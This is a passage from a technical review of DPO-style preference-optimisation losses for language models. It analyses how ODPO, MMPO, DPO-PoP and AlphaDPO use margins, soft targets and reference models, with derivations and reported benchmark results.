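and the gradient weight at the first update is g/(1 + g). A pair with a score gap of 2 starts at 0.67. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.33, and a gap of 0.01 gives only 0.01. Once Δ is large, the weight is close to g · e^(−Δ), in direct proportion to the score gap, which is how the multiplied loss behaves too.

In the sentiment experiment, the score depends on a classifier that labels each review positive or negative. A positive review scores 1 plus the probability that it is positive, which gives a score between 1.5 and 2. A negative review scores 1 minus the probability that it is negative, which gives a score between 0 and 0.5. Two reviews with opposite labels therefore differ by 1 to 2, and their offset is between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same label differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. ODPO thus adds little to the margin for pairs with opposite labels,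 and much of its effect probably comes from giving less weight to pairs with the same label.

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO and SLiC-HF, which use the scores only to decide which response is better. Their results can show that score gaps are useful, but can't distinguish the effect of using them as margins from that of using them as weights. A fair baseline would be DPO with near ties removed, or with each pair weighted by its score gap.

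### Experiments with ODPO

The sentiment task started from GPT2-Large, fine-tuned on film reviews. The model generated two continuations for the opening of each review, and the classifier's scores determined which one was preferred. Amini and colleagues trained DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5, sampled twice from each trained model, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model. They then identified the points on the Pareto front, where no other point had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. The toxicity task had the same design but used GPT-Neo 2.7B, prompts likely to elicit toxic text, and six values of β.

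| Task and number of pairs | ODPO's share of the front, smallest dataset | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Toxicity: 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 57% |

A share of the front doesn't measure how far ahead the winning points are. Two points in three and four points in seven would also give shares of 66% and 57%, so some fronts may have had very few points. A separate comparison at β = 0.5 is more informative. The reward here is the probability of positive sentiment.

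| Sentiment pairs | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.3 | 18.7 |

ODPO's reward is higher at each size. The 90% confidence intervals overlap for the divergence but not for the reward, so the reward result is firmer.

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity below the starting model's level, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to ODPO. Amini and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for ODPO when data are scarce. But DPO improved so sharply between 9,000 and 10,000 pairs that it seems to have been near a threshold in the amount of training, and a few more passes over the smaller dataset might have been enough to cross it.

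For the summarisation task, Amini and colleagues used Reddit posts about relationships whose summaries people had rated on a seven-point scale, and set the offset to the logarithm of the difference in rating. Summaries one point apart get an offset of zero, and those three points apart get 1.1. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.5 and had GPT-4 compare its output with human-written summaries. ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at all five sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), and the difference was significant at two of them.

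ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Each figure comes from 100 posts and has a standard error of about 5 points. Only the 62% is clearly above chance, and the average is 53.6%. The one task in which people supplied the scores therefore gives weak support for ODPO over DPO.

Amini and colleagues also varied f and α on the sentiment task. With 5,000 pairs, using the logarithm of the score gap gave a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while using the gap directly required a divergence of about 1 for the same reward. Using the difference between the logarithms of the two scores fell in between, and all three versions beat DPO. For α, they tried seven values from 0 to 1 with 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5. Raising α tended to increase both the reward and the drift from the starting model. Lowering β in DPO typically has the same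 effect, so adding an offset may just be an indirect way of lowering β.

### When an offset is a change of β

Under ideal conditions, it is exactly that. Take two responses A and B with a true reward gap of s, and suppose that Bradley-Terry holds, so that a share p = σ(s) of raters prefers A. Suppose too that the score gap equals s, that f is the identity, and that the offset changes sign when the label flips. A label for A then has an offset of αs and a label for B has −αs. With many labels, the average loss is

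−p log σ(Δ − αs) − (1 − p) log σ(−(Δ − αs)).

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with Δ − αs in the place of Δ. It is lowest where σ(Δ − αs) = p, which means Δ − αs = s, and so

Δ = (1 + α)s.

DPO's implicit gap is βh, where h is the change in the log-probability difference since the start of training. The optimum with the offset is therefore h = (1 + α)s/β. Plain DPO has its optimum at h = s/β, so it reaches the same policy with β/(1 + α) in place of β. For example, an offset with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the same policy as plain DPO at β = 0.05.

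The scores add nothing in this case because the label frequencies already reflect how strong each preference is. The result is also consistent with the general point in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) that preference data determine only the ratio between the reward's scale and the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Scaling up every reward by the same factor is therefore indistinguishable from lowering β.

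The equivalence is fragile, though. The next table gives fitted gaps for the three pairs from the discussion of constant margins, with α = 1. In the last column, the offset is s whichever response the rater chose, so the constant-margin formula applies with γ = s.

| Share preferring A | No offset | Offset flips with the label | Offset always positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
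| 75% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.87 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.89 | 5.83 |

Every gap doubles when the offset flips. Otherwise, the clearest pair's gap still almost doubles but the near tie's gap hardly changes, and no single value of β can produce that uneven change.

Other choices of f also break the equivalence. If the offset flips with the label, the fitted gap is s + αf(s), which multiplies every gap by the same factor only when f is proportional to s. With a logarithm and α = 1, the fitted gap for the near tie would be 0.20 + log 0.20 = −1.4, and the policy would learn to prefer the worse response. Amini and colleagues avoid this because they never train on a label that contradicts the score. Scoring errors matter too, because an error of 1 in a pair's score gap shifts its fitted gap by α, however many people label the pair.

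The equivalence fails most completely when labels are deterministic, as they are in all three ODPO tasks. The higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, so Δ has no finite optimum, as with a constant margin. A pair trained by itself ends up with a gap of roughly γ plus the logarithm of the training time. DPO would therefore drive the two work-stress pairs to the same gap. With α = 5 and f equal to the identity, their offsets are 0.5 and 3.5, so ODPO would leave their gaps about 3 apart. Changing β can't produce this difference, because the two pairs have identical labels, which lack the score information that the offset supplies.

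The sentiment results fit this account. ODPO mostly achieved higher reward than DPO at a similar KL divergence. Amini and colleagues varied β for both methods, so if an offset only lowered β, the two would have traced the same curve of reward against divergence. At the same β, DPO's divergence also rose from 0.39 to 32.3 when the data doubled, which is hard to explain if β fixes the optimum of the loss.

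### MMPO turns the score gap into a soft target

A score gap can also enter the loss in places other than an offset. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a method called MAPPO that uses it to adjust β on the rejected response alone. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces MMPO, which replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability,

t = σ(k · score gap),

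and trains with the loss

−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ).

The paper writes the coefficient k as γ, but it is not a target margin. Training acts as if a share t of raters preferred the better response. The pull on Δ is t − σ(Δ), which is zero at Δ = k · score gap and negative beyond it. MMPO can therefore reach, with one graded label per pair, the kind of finite gap that DPO reaches only when raters disagree. If the scores matched the true reward gaps and k were 1, the three pairs above would end up with the same gaps as under DPO with many raters per pair.

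For the work-stress pairs, k = 5 gives target probabilities of 62% and 97%, with stopping points at 0.5 and 3.5. An offset with α = 5 gives margins of the same size. The table shows how strongly each method pulls towards a larger gap.

| Implicit gap Δ | Near tie, soft target | Near tie, offset | Clear pair, soft target | Clear pair, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
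| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 3.5 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −0.38 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

With an offset, the pull is still 0.50 when the pair's margin reaches the offset, so training keeps pushing the margin higher. With a soft target, the pull falls to zero when the pair reaches the target t, and reverses if the pair overshoots. This backward pull can never be stronger than 1 − t, which shrinks as the score gap grows. The limit is 0.38 for the near tie but only 0.03 for the clear pair, so a clear pair can overshoot with little resistance. The backward pull from IPO's squared loss has no such limit and keeps growing the further a pair overshoots.

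The methods also weight the pairs differently early in training. At Δ = 0, the soft target gives the clear pair nearly four times as much weight as the near tie, while the offset gives it 1.6 times as much. The smaller weight on the near tie helps if its label is wrong, because the policy learns little from it. Neither method offers much protection against a judge that gives the worse response a much higher score, since both then train the policy strongly toward that response.

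MMPO's results depend on k. As k grows, every target approaches 100% and the loss becomes DPO's. When k is near zero, every target is close to 50%, and training pushes the relative probability of the two responses back towards the reference model's. The right value of k depends on the scale of the scores, since a difference of 1 means much more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one. ODPO has the same problem with α, and Amini and colleagues leave the scaling of offsets on other tasks to future work.

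*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO) reports better results than the standard losses on both human and AI feedback, for policies and reward models. The main benchmarks were MT-Bench and RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. A 7B model trained with MMPO had the best RewardBench score of any model its size as of June 2024. MMPO also overfitted less than DPO over repeated passes through the data.

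MMPO also gave better-calibrated models than DPO, according to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. A model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 70% of the time. MMPO's loss trains for something close to this, since DPO with one label per pair pushes every probability towards 100% and MMPO doesn't. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that the policy writes better answers. MT-Bench does measure answers, but its scores barely separated the methods in the SimPO comparison. RewardBench is a stricter test of the soft targets than calibration is, because it scores only whether a model puts the right response first, not how well it sizes the gap.

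## Margins inferred by comparing preferences: DPO-PoP

Two annotators who agree that one response is better can still grade the difference differently, because they interpret the scale differently. A margin computed from such grades, as in ODPO, therefore depends partly on who did the grading. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) instead proposes showing an annotator two preference pairs, each with its preferred response marked, and asking which preference is stronger. This judgement is less precise than a grade. With the two work-stress pairs, the annotator would only have to notice that sharing your worries beats drinking more alcohol by more than hiking beats stretching. The two pairs don't need to share a prompt.

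In terms of rewards, "A over B" is a stronger preference than "C over D" if

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The annotation doesn't quantify the difference within either pair. The training method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), therefore uses the policy's current implicit reward gap on the weaker pair as the target margin for the stronger pair.

### The loss

Write Δ_s for the implicit gap on the stronger pair and Δ_w for the gap on the weaker pair. The loss on one comparison is

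−log σ(Δ_s − γ), where γ is Δ_w clipped to the range from 0 to M.

The update treats γ as a constant, so the comparison trains the policy only on the stronger pair. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking Δ_w, even to the point where the policy prefers the worse response in the weaker pair. Chittepu and colleagues clip the margin because unlimited margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode, and they set M to 10. They compute Δ_w from a copy of the policy whose parameters are a running average of the policy's own, so that margins change gradually.

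If the policy has a gap of 1 on the clear work-stress pair, the loss on that pair depends on the gap for the near tie.

| Gap on the near tie | Margin for the clear pair | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 10 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the policy ranks the near tie wrongly, so the margin is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. In the third row, the policy separates the near tie more than the clear pair, which contradicts the annotation, and the weight on the clear pair is more than twice DPO's.

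Chittepu and colleagues describe the weaker pair's gap as a lower bound on the stronger pair's gap. Because the loss is logistic, it has no cut-off at the bound, and training keeps widening the stronger pair's gap beyond it. At the first update every gap is still zero, so there is no bound and DPO-PoP starts out as plain DPO. Its margins grow as the policy learns.

This makes the margins depend on a model that is still in training. Wider gaps on some pairs raise the margins on others, whose gaps then widen too. The upper limit does little to restrain this, since with β = 0.1 a margin of 10 is 100 units of log-probability. The policy's errors also affect the margins. If the policy has a large gap on a near tie for a bad reason, such as a preference for longer answers, any stronger pair compared with that near tie gets too large a margin. The slow-moving copy also takes extra memory, because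 it is a third model alongside the policy and the reference.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains a reward model on similar information without freezing the weaker pair. Its loss ranks several preferences by strength and places a fixed score of zero at the bottom of the ranking, which discourages the model from reversing the weak ones. If the gap is 1 on the clear pair and 1.5 on the near tie, the loss widens the first gap with a weight of 0.67 and narrows the second with a weight of 0.36. DPO-PoP can correct the order only by widening the clear pair's gap.

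### Choosing which preferences to compare

Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs in which language models had scored the responses. When comparing two pairs, they counted the one with the larger score gap as the stronger preference. They dropped comparisons whose gaps differed by less than 1, and then discarded the scores. The dataset allows about 1.8 billion comparisons, of which they used 120,000, or two for each preference (k = 2).

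DPO-PoP chooses the comparisons in two ways. Iterative sampling compares each preference with two weaker ones, so that every preference gets the same amount of training. Random sampling draws two preferences and trains on the stronger one. If we ignore the dropped comparisons, random sampling trains on a preference stronger than 90% of the others about 3.6 times on average, and on one stronger than only 10% about 0.4 times. It therefore gives clear pairs more updates as well as a margin.

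Iterative sampling would be expensive with real annotators. An annotator would have to make about 20 comparisons on average to find two weaker partners for a preference at the 10th percentile of strength, whereas random sampling uses every comparison.

### Results with labels made from scores

The main experiments compared six methods for training Llama 3.2 3B, all with β = 0.1 and six random seeds per method. Test accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the trained model classified correctly. Win rates are against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback. All figures are percentages.

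| Method | Test accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 | 75.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 | 75.8 |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 | 77.5 |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 | 77.1 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 | 76.7 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 | 78.9 |

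DPO-PoP with random sampling did best on the three measures other than test accuracy. Its lead over score-gap margins was within the error bars for the UltraRM win rate but slightly outside them on AlpacaEval 2. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with length-controlled win rates of 14.6% for random sampling, 11.2% for score-gap margins and 10.4% for plain DPO.

It is surprising that a method that uses only the order of the score gaps could beat one that uses the gaps themselves. This may be because the raw score gap is a poor margin. Chittepu and colleagues' baseline uses the gap unscaled, but Amini and colleagues got better results on their sentiment task from its logarithm. Random sampling also gives more updates to strong preferences. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because multiplying the loss by the score gap has a similar effect but did worse than random sampling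 on all the generation measures.

A high UltraRM score doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. In one published example, a request for street food vendors in Austin, Texas, UltraRM gave the random-sampling model's answer 5.7 and plain DPO's 0.4. The higher-scoring answer calls La Condesa a seafood cart, but another model's answer calls it a trendy Mexican restaurant, so at least one description is probably wrong.

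### The effect of longer training

With k = 2, DPO-PoP makes twice as many updates as the baselines, which pass once through the original preferences. An experiment on a subset of 7,500 preferences gives a rough idea of how much the extra updates matter, since at k = 1 DPO-PoP makes the same number of updates as the baselines. The win rates are against plain DPO trained on the same subset.

| Comparisons per preference (k) | Accuracy, iterative | Accuracy, random | Win rate, iterative | Win rate, random |
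|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 55 | 57 |
| 2 | 67 | 66 | 68 | 71 |
| 4 | 65 | 66 | 77 | 77 |
| 8 | 64 | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| 16 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 |

A fixed margin of 1 had a win rate of 56% on this subset, and score-gap margins had 60%. With equal training, DPO-PoP classified preferences slightly more accurately than the baselines, which reached 64% to 65%, but its responses were no better than those from score-gap margins. The large win rates came only with more updates. At a batch size of 64, one pass through 7,500 preferences is only about 117 updates, so plain DPO might also have improved a lot with a second pass. The decline at k = 16 looks like overoptimisation.

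### Classification against generation

On the full dataset, iterative sampling raised accuracy by about nine points over plain DPO, but its responses won less often than those from random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues call this a trade-off between discriminative and generative performance. When they split the results by score gap, iterative sampling classified more weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones. They suspect that it overfits to noisy labels on the weak preferences. They recommend it only for classifying preferences similar to the training data, and recommend random sampling for generating good responses.

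The trade-off is between the two sampling strategies, and iterative sampling still had higher average win rates than plain DPO on both models. The trade-off may depend on the amount of data, because on the 7,500-preference subset the two strategies hardly differed in accuracy at k = 1 or 2 and had equal win rates at k = 4.

Chittepu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. For a linear reward function trained on n pairs with margins m_1 to m_n, they prove that the chance of misranking a new pair is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

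(average training loss)/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(1/m_1² + … + 1/m_n²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

Λ and R limit the size of the model's weights and inputs, respectively. Small margins make the middle term larger, since a margin of 0.1 contributes 100 to the sum under the root, while a margin of 0.7 contributes about 2. Random sampling trains less on weak preferences, so Chittepu and colleagues expect it to have a smaller middle term and generalise better.

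But larger margins also raise the training loss in the first term, so the middle term alone doesn't determine which method has the lower bound. The bound also requires every margin to be above zero, whereas DPO-PoP's margins start at zero and return there whenever the policy misranks the weaker pair. More importantly, the bound applies only to new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as in the UltraFeedback test, where iterative sampling did far better. Random sampling did better on responses written by the trained model, which the bound doesn't cover.

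The accuracy gain is hard to explain. Chittepu and colleagues reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the comparison labels at random. At 50%, a label contains no information about which preference is stronger, yet accuracy under iterative sampling rose slightly as noise increased. They suggest that noise limits overfitting to weak preferences. That could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but if the strength labels had produced the nine-point gain, randomising them should have removed it. Win rates fell with noise under both strategies, which is better evidence that the labels help generation.

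Kaufmann and colleagues saw a similar effect. Ranking preferences by a random strength beat their main Bradley-Terry baseline on test pairs from the training dataset, but not on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Better accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how strong preferences are.

### Whether people can make these comparisons

Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons between preferences from scores in one main experiment and had GPT-4.1-mini make them for 5,000 preferences in the other, so no person compared two preferences in either. The labels made from scores were also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed comparisons between preferences of similar strength. In the GPT-4.1-mini experiment, DPO-PoP with random sampling won 65% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 58% for score-gap margins. Its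 length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.4%, compared with 11.8% for score-gap margins and 8.9% for plain DPO. Its accuracy was 63%, no higher than plain DPO's. The lead over score-gap margins on AlpacaEval 2 is too small to mean much, and DPO-PoP again had twice as many updates.

GPT-4.1-mini's instructions also confused how much better one response is with how different the two responses are. They defined a preference as strong if the chosen response is clearly better, but also as weak if the two responses are very similar. Two nearly identical solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in whether the answer is right. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a paper on human choice, separates these ideas by modelling options as easier to compare when their features are more similar, for a given difference in value. It also notes that people often know which option is better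 without knowing by how much, which could make it hard to compare two such differences.

The same problem affects an earlier form of the annotation. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents. Annotators first say which of two pairs is easier to tell apart, then state a preference only for that pair, which spares them the harder judgement. But a pair can be easy to tell apart because one option is slightly better in every respect, even though the preference is weak.

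Chittepu and colleagues support their claim that comparisons are more reliable than ratings by citing studies of best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst of a few items. People in these studies compare single items, which is simpler than comparing the differences within two pairs. Evidence on graded feedback is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear, but the gain over the Bradley-Terry baseline on RewardBench 2 was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. They attribute this to noise in the ratings and an imbalance between the two categories. But in the robotics user studies in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a graded scale gave better quantitative results overall than comparisons with an "about equal" option, although users found the comparisons slightly easier. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*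 (2025) asked people how much of a fixed budget they would pay for a better response, and reports that training on these amounts improved alignment with human preferences.

Annotators could also label each pair more than once. When Kaufmann and colleagues inferred preference strength from the agreement among four annotators, the gain on RewardBench 2 was 3.0 points. Three extra labels for a pair require annotators to read six responses in total. DPO-PoP at k = 2 requires two comparisons per preference with four responses in each, so annotators read eight responses and must also judge the difference within each pair. Chittepu and colleagues' main experiments include no baseline that uses a similar amount of annotation effort for repeated labels.

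## Margins set by how far the policy has moved: AlphaDPO

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own margin without grades or extra annotation. It keeps SimPO's constant margin and adds a term that depends on how far training has already moved the policy towards the preferred response. This term requires the frozen reference model that SimPO had removed, although a developer can compute that model's log-probabilities once, before training.

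### From an implicit reference model to a margin

The derivation starts from DPO's loss and replaces the reference model with an "implicit reference model":

π̂_ref(y) = U(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)]^α.

U is a uniform distribution and α is a small positive number that the developer picks. At α = 0 only U remains, and Wu and colleagues equate this case with SimPO. Putting π̂_ref into DPO's loss gives

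−log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − γ − αM ),

where γ = β log[U(y_w) / U(y_l)] and

M = β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)].

M is the same expression as DPO's implicit gap. DPO trains the policy to widen this gap, whereas AlphaDPO uses it to measure progress on the pair and sets the margin accordingly.

The final loss differs from this one in three ways. It averages the policy's log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, and this average gap is written u below. It standardises M by subtracting the mean over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives M*. And it puts a stop-gradient, written sg, around the margin, so that each update treats the margin as a fixed number:

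−log σ( u − sg[γ + αM*] ).

Standardising matters because M is a sum over tokens and u is an average. Suppose that β = 10, both responses have 200 tokens, and training has widened the difference between their log-probabilities by 20. Then u has grown by 1 but M is 200, so with α = 0.2 the raw term αM would add 40 to the margin. M* is usually between −2 and 2, which keeps the adjustment within about 0.4 of γ. (At the first update every M is zero, and so is the standard deviation, so any implementation needs a convention for the start.)

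With the stop-gradient, the gradient weight on a pair is σ(γ + αM* − u), so the adaptive term changes the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction.

### Which pairs get the larger margin

Pairs that training has moved further than average get a margin above γ, and pairs that it has moved less, or in the wrong direction, get a margin below γ. The margin does not depend on the score gap. For example, if γ = 0.6 and α = 0.2, and the clear work-stress pair is one standard deviation above the mean while the near tie is one below, their margins are 0.8 and 0.4. A graded margin would give the same order, but the loss does not guarantee it. The order depends on the policy learning the clear pair faster, perhaps because other pairs in the data agree more often about alcohol than about hiking.

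Wu and colleagues argue that this direction protects against wrong labels. They say SimPO can put more weight on a pair when the reward estimate is wrong, while the αM term adds weight when the estimate is accurate. If correctly labelled pairs elsewhere in the data counteract a wrong label, M stays low for the mislabelled pair and its margin shrinks. But the protection is weak where it is needed most. At u = −3, lowering the margin from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the weight only from 0.97 to 0.96. A pair that is correctly labelled but hard to learn also loses weight in this way.

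Under this rule, learning a pair can also increase its weight. Suppose every response has the same length, and let s be the standard deviation across pairs of the growth in u since training began. When u grows by a small amount on one pair, its margin grows by α/s times as much. If s is below α, the margin grows faster than u, so the pair's weight increases. The table shows two pairs that started at u = 0, one whose growth is a standard deviation above the mean and one whose growth is a standard deviation below.

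| Stage and pair | Growth in u | SimPO weight | AlphaDPO margin | AlphaDPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (s = 0.1), learned more | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Early (s = 0.1), learned less | 0 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Later (s = 1), learned more | 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Later (s = 1), learned less | 0 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Early on, AlphaDPO reverses SimPO's order and favours the pair that is slightly ahead, even if it's ahead by chance. Once the gaps have spread out, SimPO's order returns, though AlphaDPO still weakens it. At s = 1 and α = 0.2, AlphaDPO cancels a fifth of the difference SimPO makes between the two pairs, measured inside σ.

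### Whether SimPO has a uniform reference model

The derivation needs γ to be a constant, and a uniform distribution over tokens doesn't supply one. If the vocabulary has V tokens and each is equally likely at every position, a response of |y| tokens has log U(y) = −|y| log V. The difference within a pair is therefore

log U(y_w) − log U(y_l) = (|y_l| − |y_w|) log V.

With a uniform reference model U, the "constant" margin depends on the lengths of the two responses. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log V is about 11.8. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the other has 100, the difference in log U is about −1,180, and with β = 2.5 the margin would be roughly −2,900. Averaging over tokens removes the dependence on length, but it also removes the margin, since log U(y)/|y| is −log V for every response. A uniform reference model thus leads to SimPO with γ = 0, as Çağatan and Akgün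 also derive.

In their proof, Wu and colleagues assume that the two responses come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary", so that the difference depends on fixed subset probabilities and not on length. This is hard to accept, because real responses to the same prompt share most of their common words. The assumption can be made to work algebraically after averaging. If preferred responses drew uniformly from V_w tokens and rejected ones from V_l tokens, the margin would be the constant β log(V_l/V_w). But a response's reference probability would then depend on whether it is preferred, and DPO's derivation uses one reference distribution for both responses.

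The justification for the constant fails, but the loss is unaffected because a developer can subtract any constant. The constant does matter in practice. When Wu and colleagues set γ to zero and kept the adaptive term, the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model fell from 58.7% to 51.2%, below SimPO's 55.6%.

### What happens at α = 1

According to Wu and colleagues, the implicit reference at α = 1 incorporates the ratio between policy and reference "as in DPO". Substitution gives something else. Before the averaging and standardising, the expression inside σ is

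(1 − α) β log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)] + α β log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] − γ.

At α = 1, the policy's terms cancel, leaving only β log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] − γ. Without a stop-gradient, the loss would then be constant and the policy would learn nothing.

The policy still learns with the stop-gradient, because the update differentiates only the first part of the loss. But each pair's gradient weight is σ(γ − β log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)]), which doesn't change as the policy learns the pair. In the earlier example, where the reference model favours the rejected response by 40 units of log-probability, β = 0.1 and γ = 0 give a weight of 0.98 throughout training, whereas DPO's weight drops to 0.05. Because its weights never fall, this loss is closer to the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues abandoned than to DPO.

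*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes AlphaDPO's margin as an interpolation between policy and reference, which matches the formula for α between 0 and 1. But the reference term has the opposite sign to DPO's. Gupta and colleagues show that adding a reference model to SimPO in the ordinary way gives each pair a margin that rises when the reference favours the preferred response. In AlphaDPO, for a fixed current policy, the margin rises when the reference favours the rejected response. Increasing α therefore moves the loss away from DPO.

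Exact cancellation doesn't occur in the final loss, since u is an average, M* is standardised, and the tuned values of α don't exceed 0.2. A version of it occurs when s equals α in the feedback calculation above, where a pair's progress has no effect on its weight. This may also explain why win rates fell when Wu and colleagues removed the stop-gradient. The win rate of the Llama 3 model, trained with α = 0.2, fell from 58.7% to 2.7%, while that of a Mistral model trained with α = 0.05 fell from 32.3% to 27.2%. If gradients flow through M*, and the mean and standard deviation are treated as constants, the slope of the loss changes sign whenever s is below α. Early updates would then push the policy towards the rejected responses, and a larger α would make this phase last longer.

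### The link to KL divergence

Wu and colleagues also claim that AlphaDPO controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model. They base this on a resemblance to TDPO, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, designed to control drift one token at a time. TDPO subtracts a margin δ from DPO's implicit gap:

δ = β · D(y_l) − β · D(y_w).

D(y) is the sequential KL divergence, which is the sum, over all positions in response y, of the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token distribution and the policy's. Each term is an average over every token the reference model could have produced at that position.

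To turn δ into M, Wu and colleagues replace each average with the log-ratio for the one token that the response actually contains. The sum then collapses to log[π_ref(y) / π(y)], and the difference between the two responses is M. (The proof in their appendix has this ratio upside down and then changes the sign without explanation, but the version in the main text is consistent.)

Unlike a KL divergence, a single log-ratio can be negative. Suppose both responses are one token long, "yes" is preferred to "no", the reference model gives each 50%, and the policy gives "yes" 80%. The KL divergence is 0.22, and the log-ratio is −0.47 for "yes" and 0.92 for "no". Both responses have the same divergence because it depends only on the distribution at the first position, so δ is zero, while M is 1.39β. For one-token responses, δ is always zero, whatever the policy has learned, and M equals DPO's full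 implicit gap.

The replacement would be right on average if the responses were random samples from the reference model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) states the general rule that token-level divergences add up to the divergence between whole responses when the first of the two models generates the preceding text. Preference pairs aren't random samples, even when the starting model wrote them, because a judge selected them as better and worse. Training then raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, which pushes their log-ratios in opposite directions.

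The stop-gradient weakens the link further. In the first version of TDPO, gradients flow through δ, so each update acts directly on the divergence. With the stop-gradient, AlphaDPO's margin only reweights pairs. Because M* is larger where the policy has moved more, the margin pushes the policy to move further on those pairs.

Wu and colleagues found that the divergence stayed level or fell slightly as α rose, compared with SimPO. At four checkpoints during training, AlphaDPO's win rate fell modestly as divergence grew. These results support the claim better than the algebra does. They also replaced M with δ in AlphaDPO's loss, which lowered the length-controlled win rate from 58.7% to 56.9%. The original TDPO reached 52.8%. They attribute M's advantage to errors in the reference model's token-level probabilities, but the two terms are different enough that the result may have little to do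 with approximating a divergence.

An earlier version of the paper also justified AlphaDPO by arguing that its loss is, up to a small error, a lower bound on the loss of online SimPO, which trains on responses from a recent copy of the policy. But minimising a lower bound doesn't ensure that the online loss is small. The proof also used a nonstandard online loss. The standard way to imitate fresh samples with stored pairs is to multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of policy to reference probability for both responses. Wu and colleagues inverted the ratio for the rejected response because they didn't want to give more weight to bad responses that the policy had made more probable.

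### Results on Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2

Wu and colleagues used the same training data as SimPO and started from three publicly released chat models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained Llama 3 on two datasets, the second labelled by a stronger reward model. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
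|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, new labels | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 60.8 |

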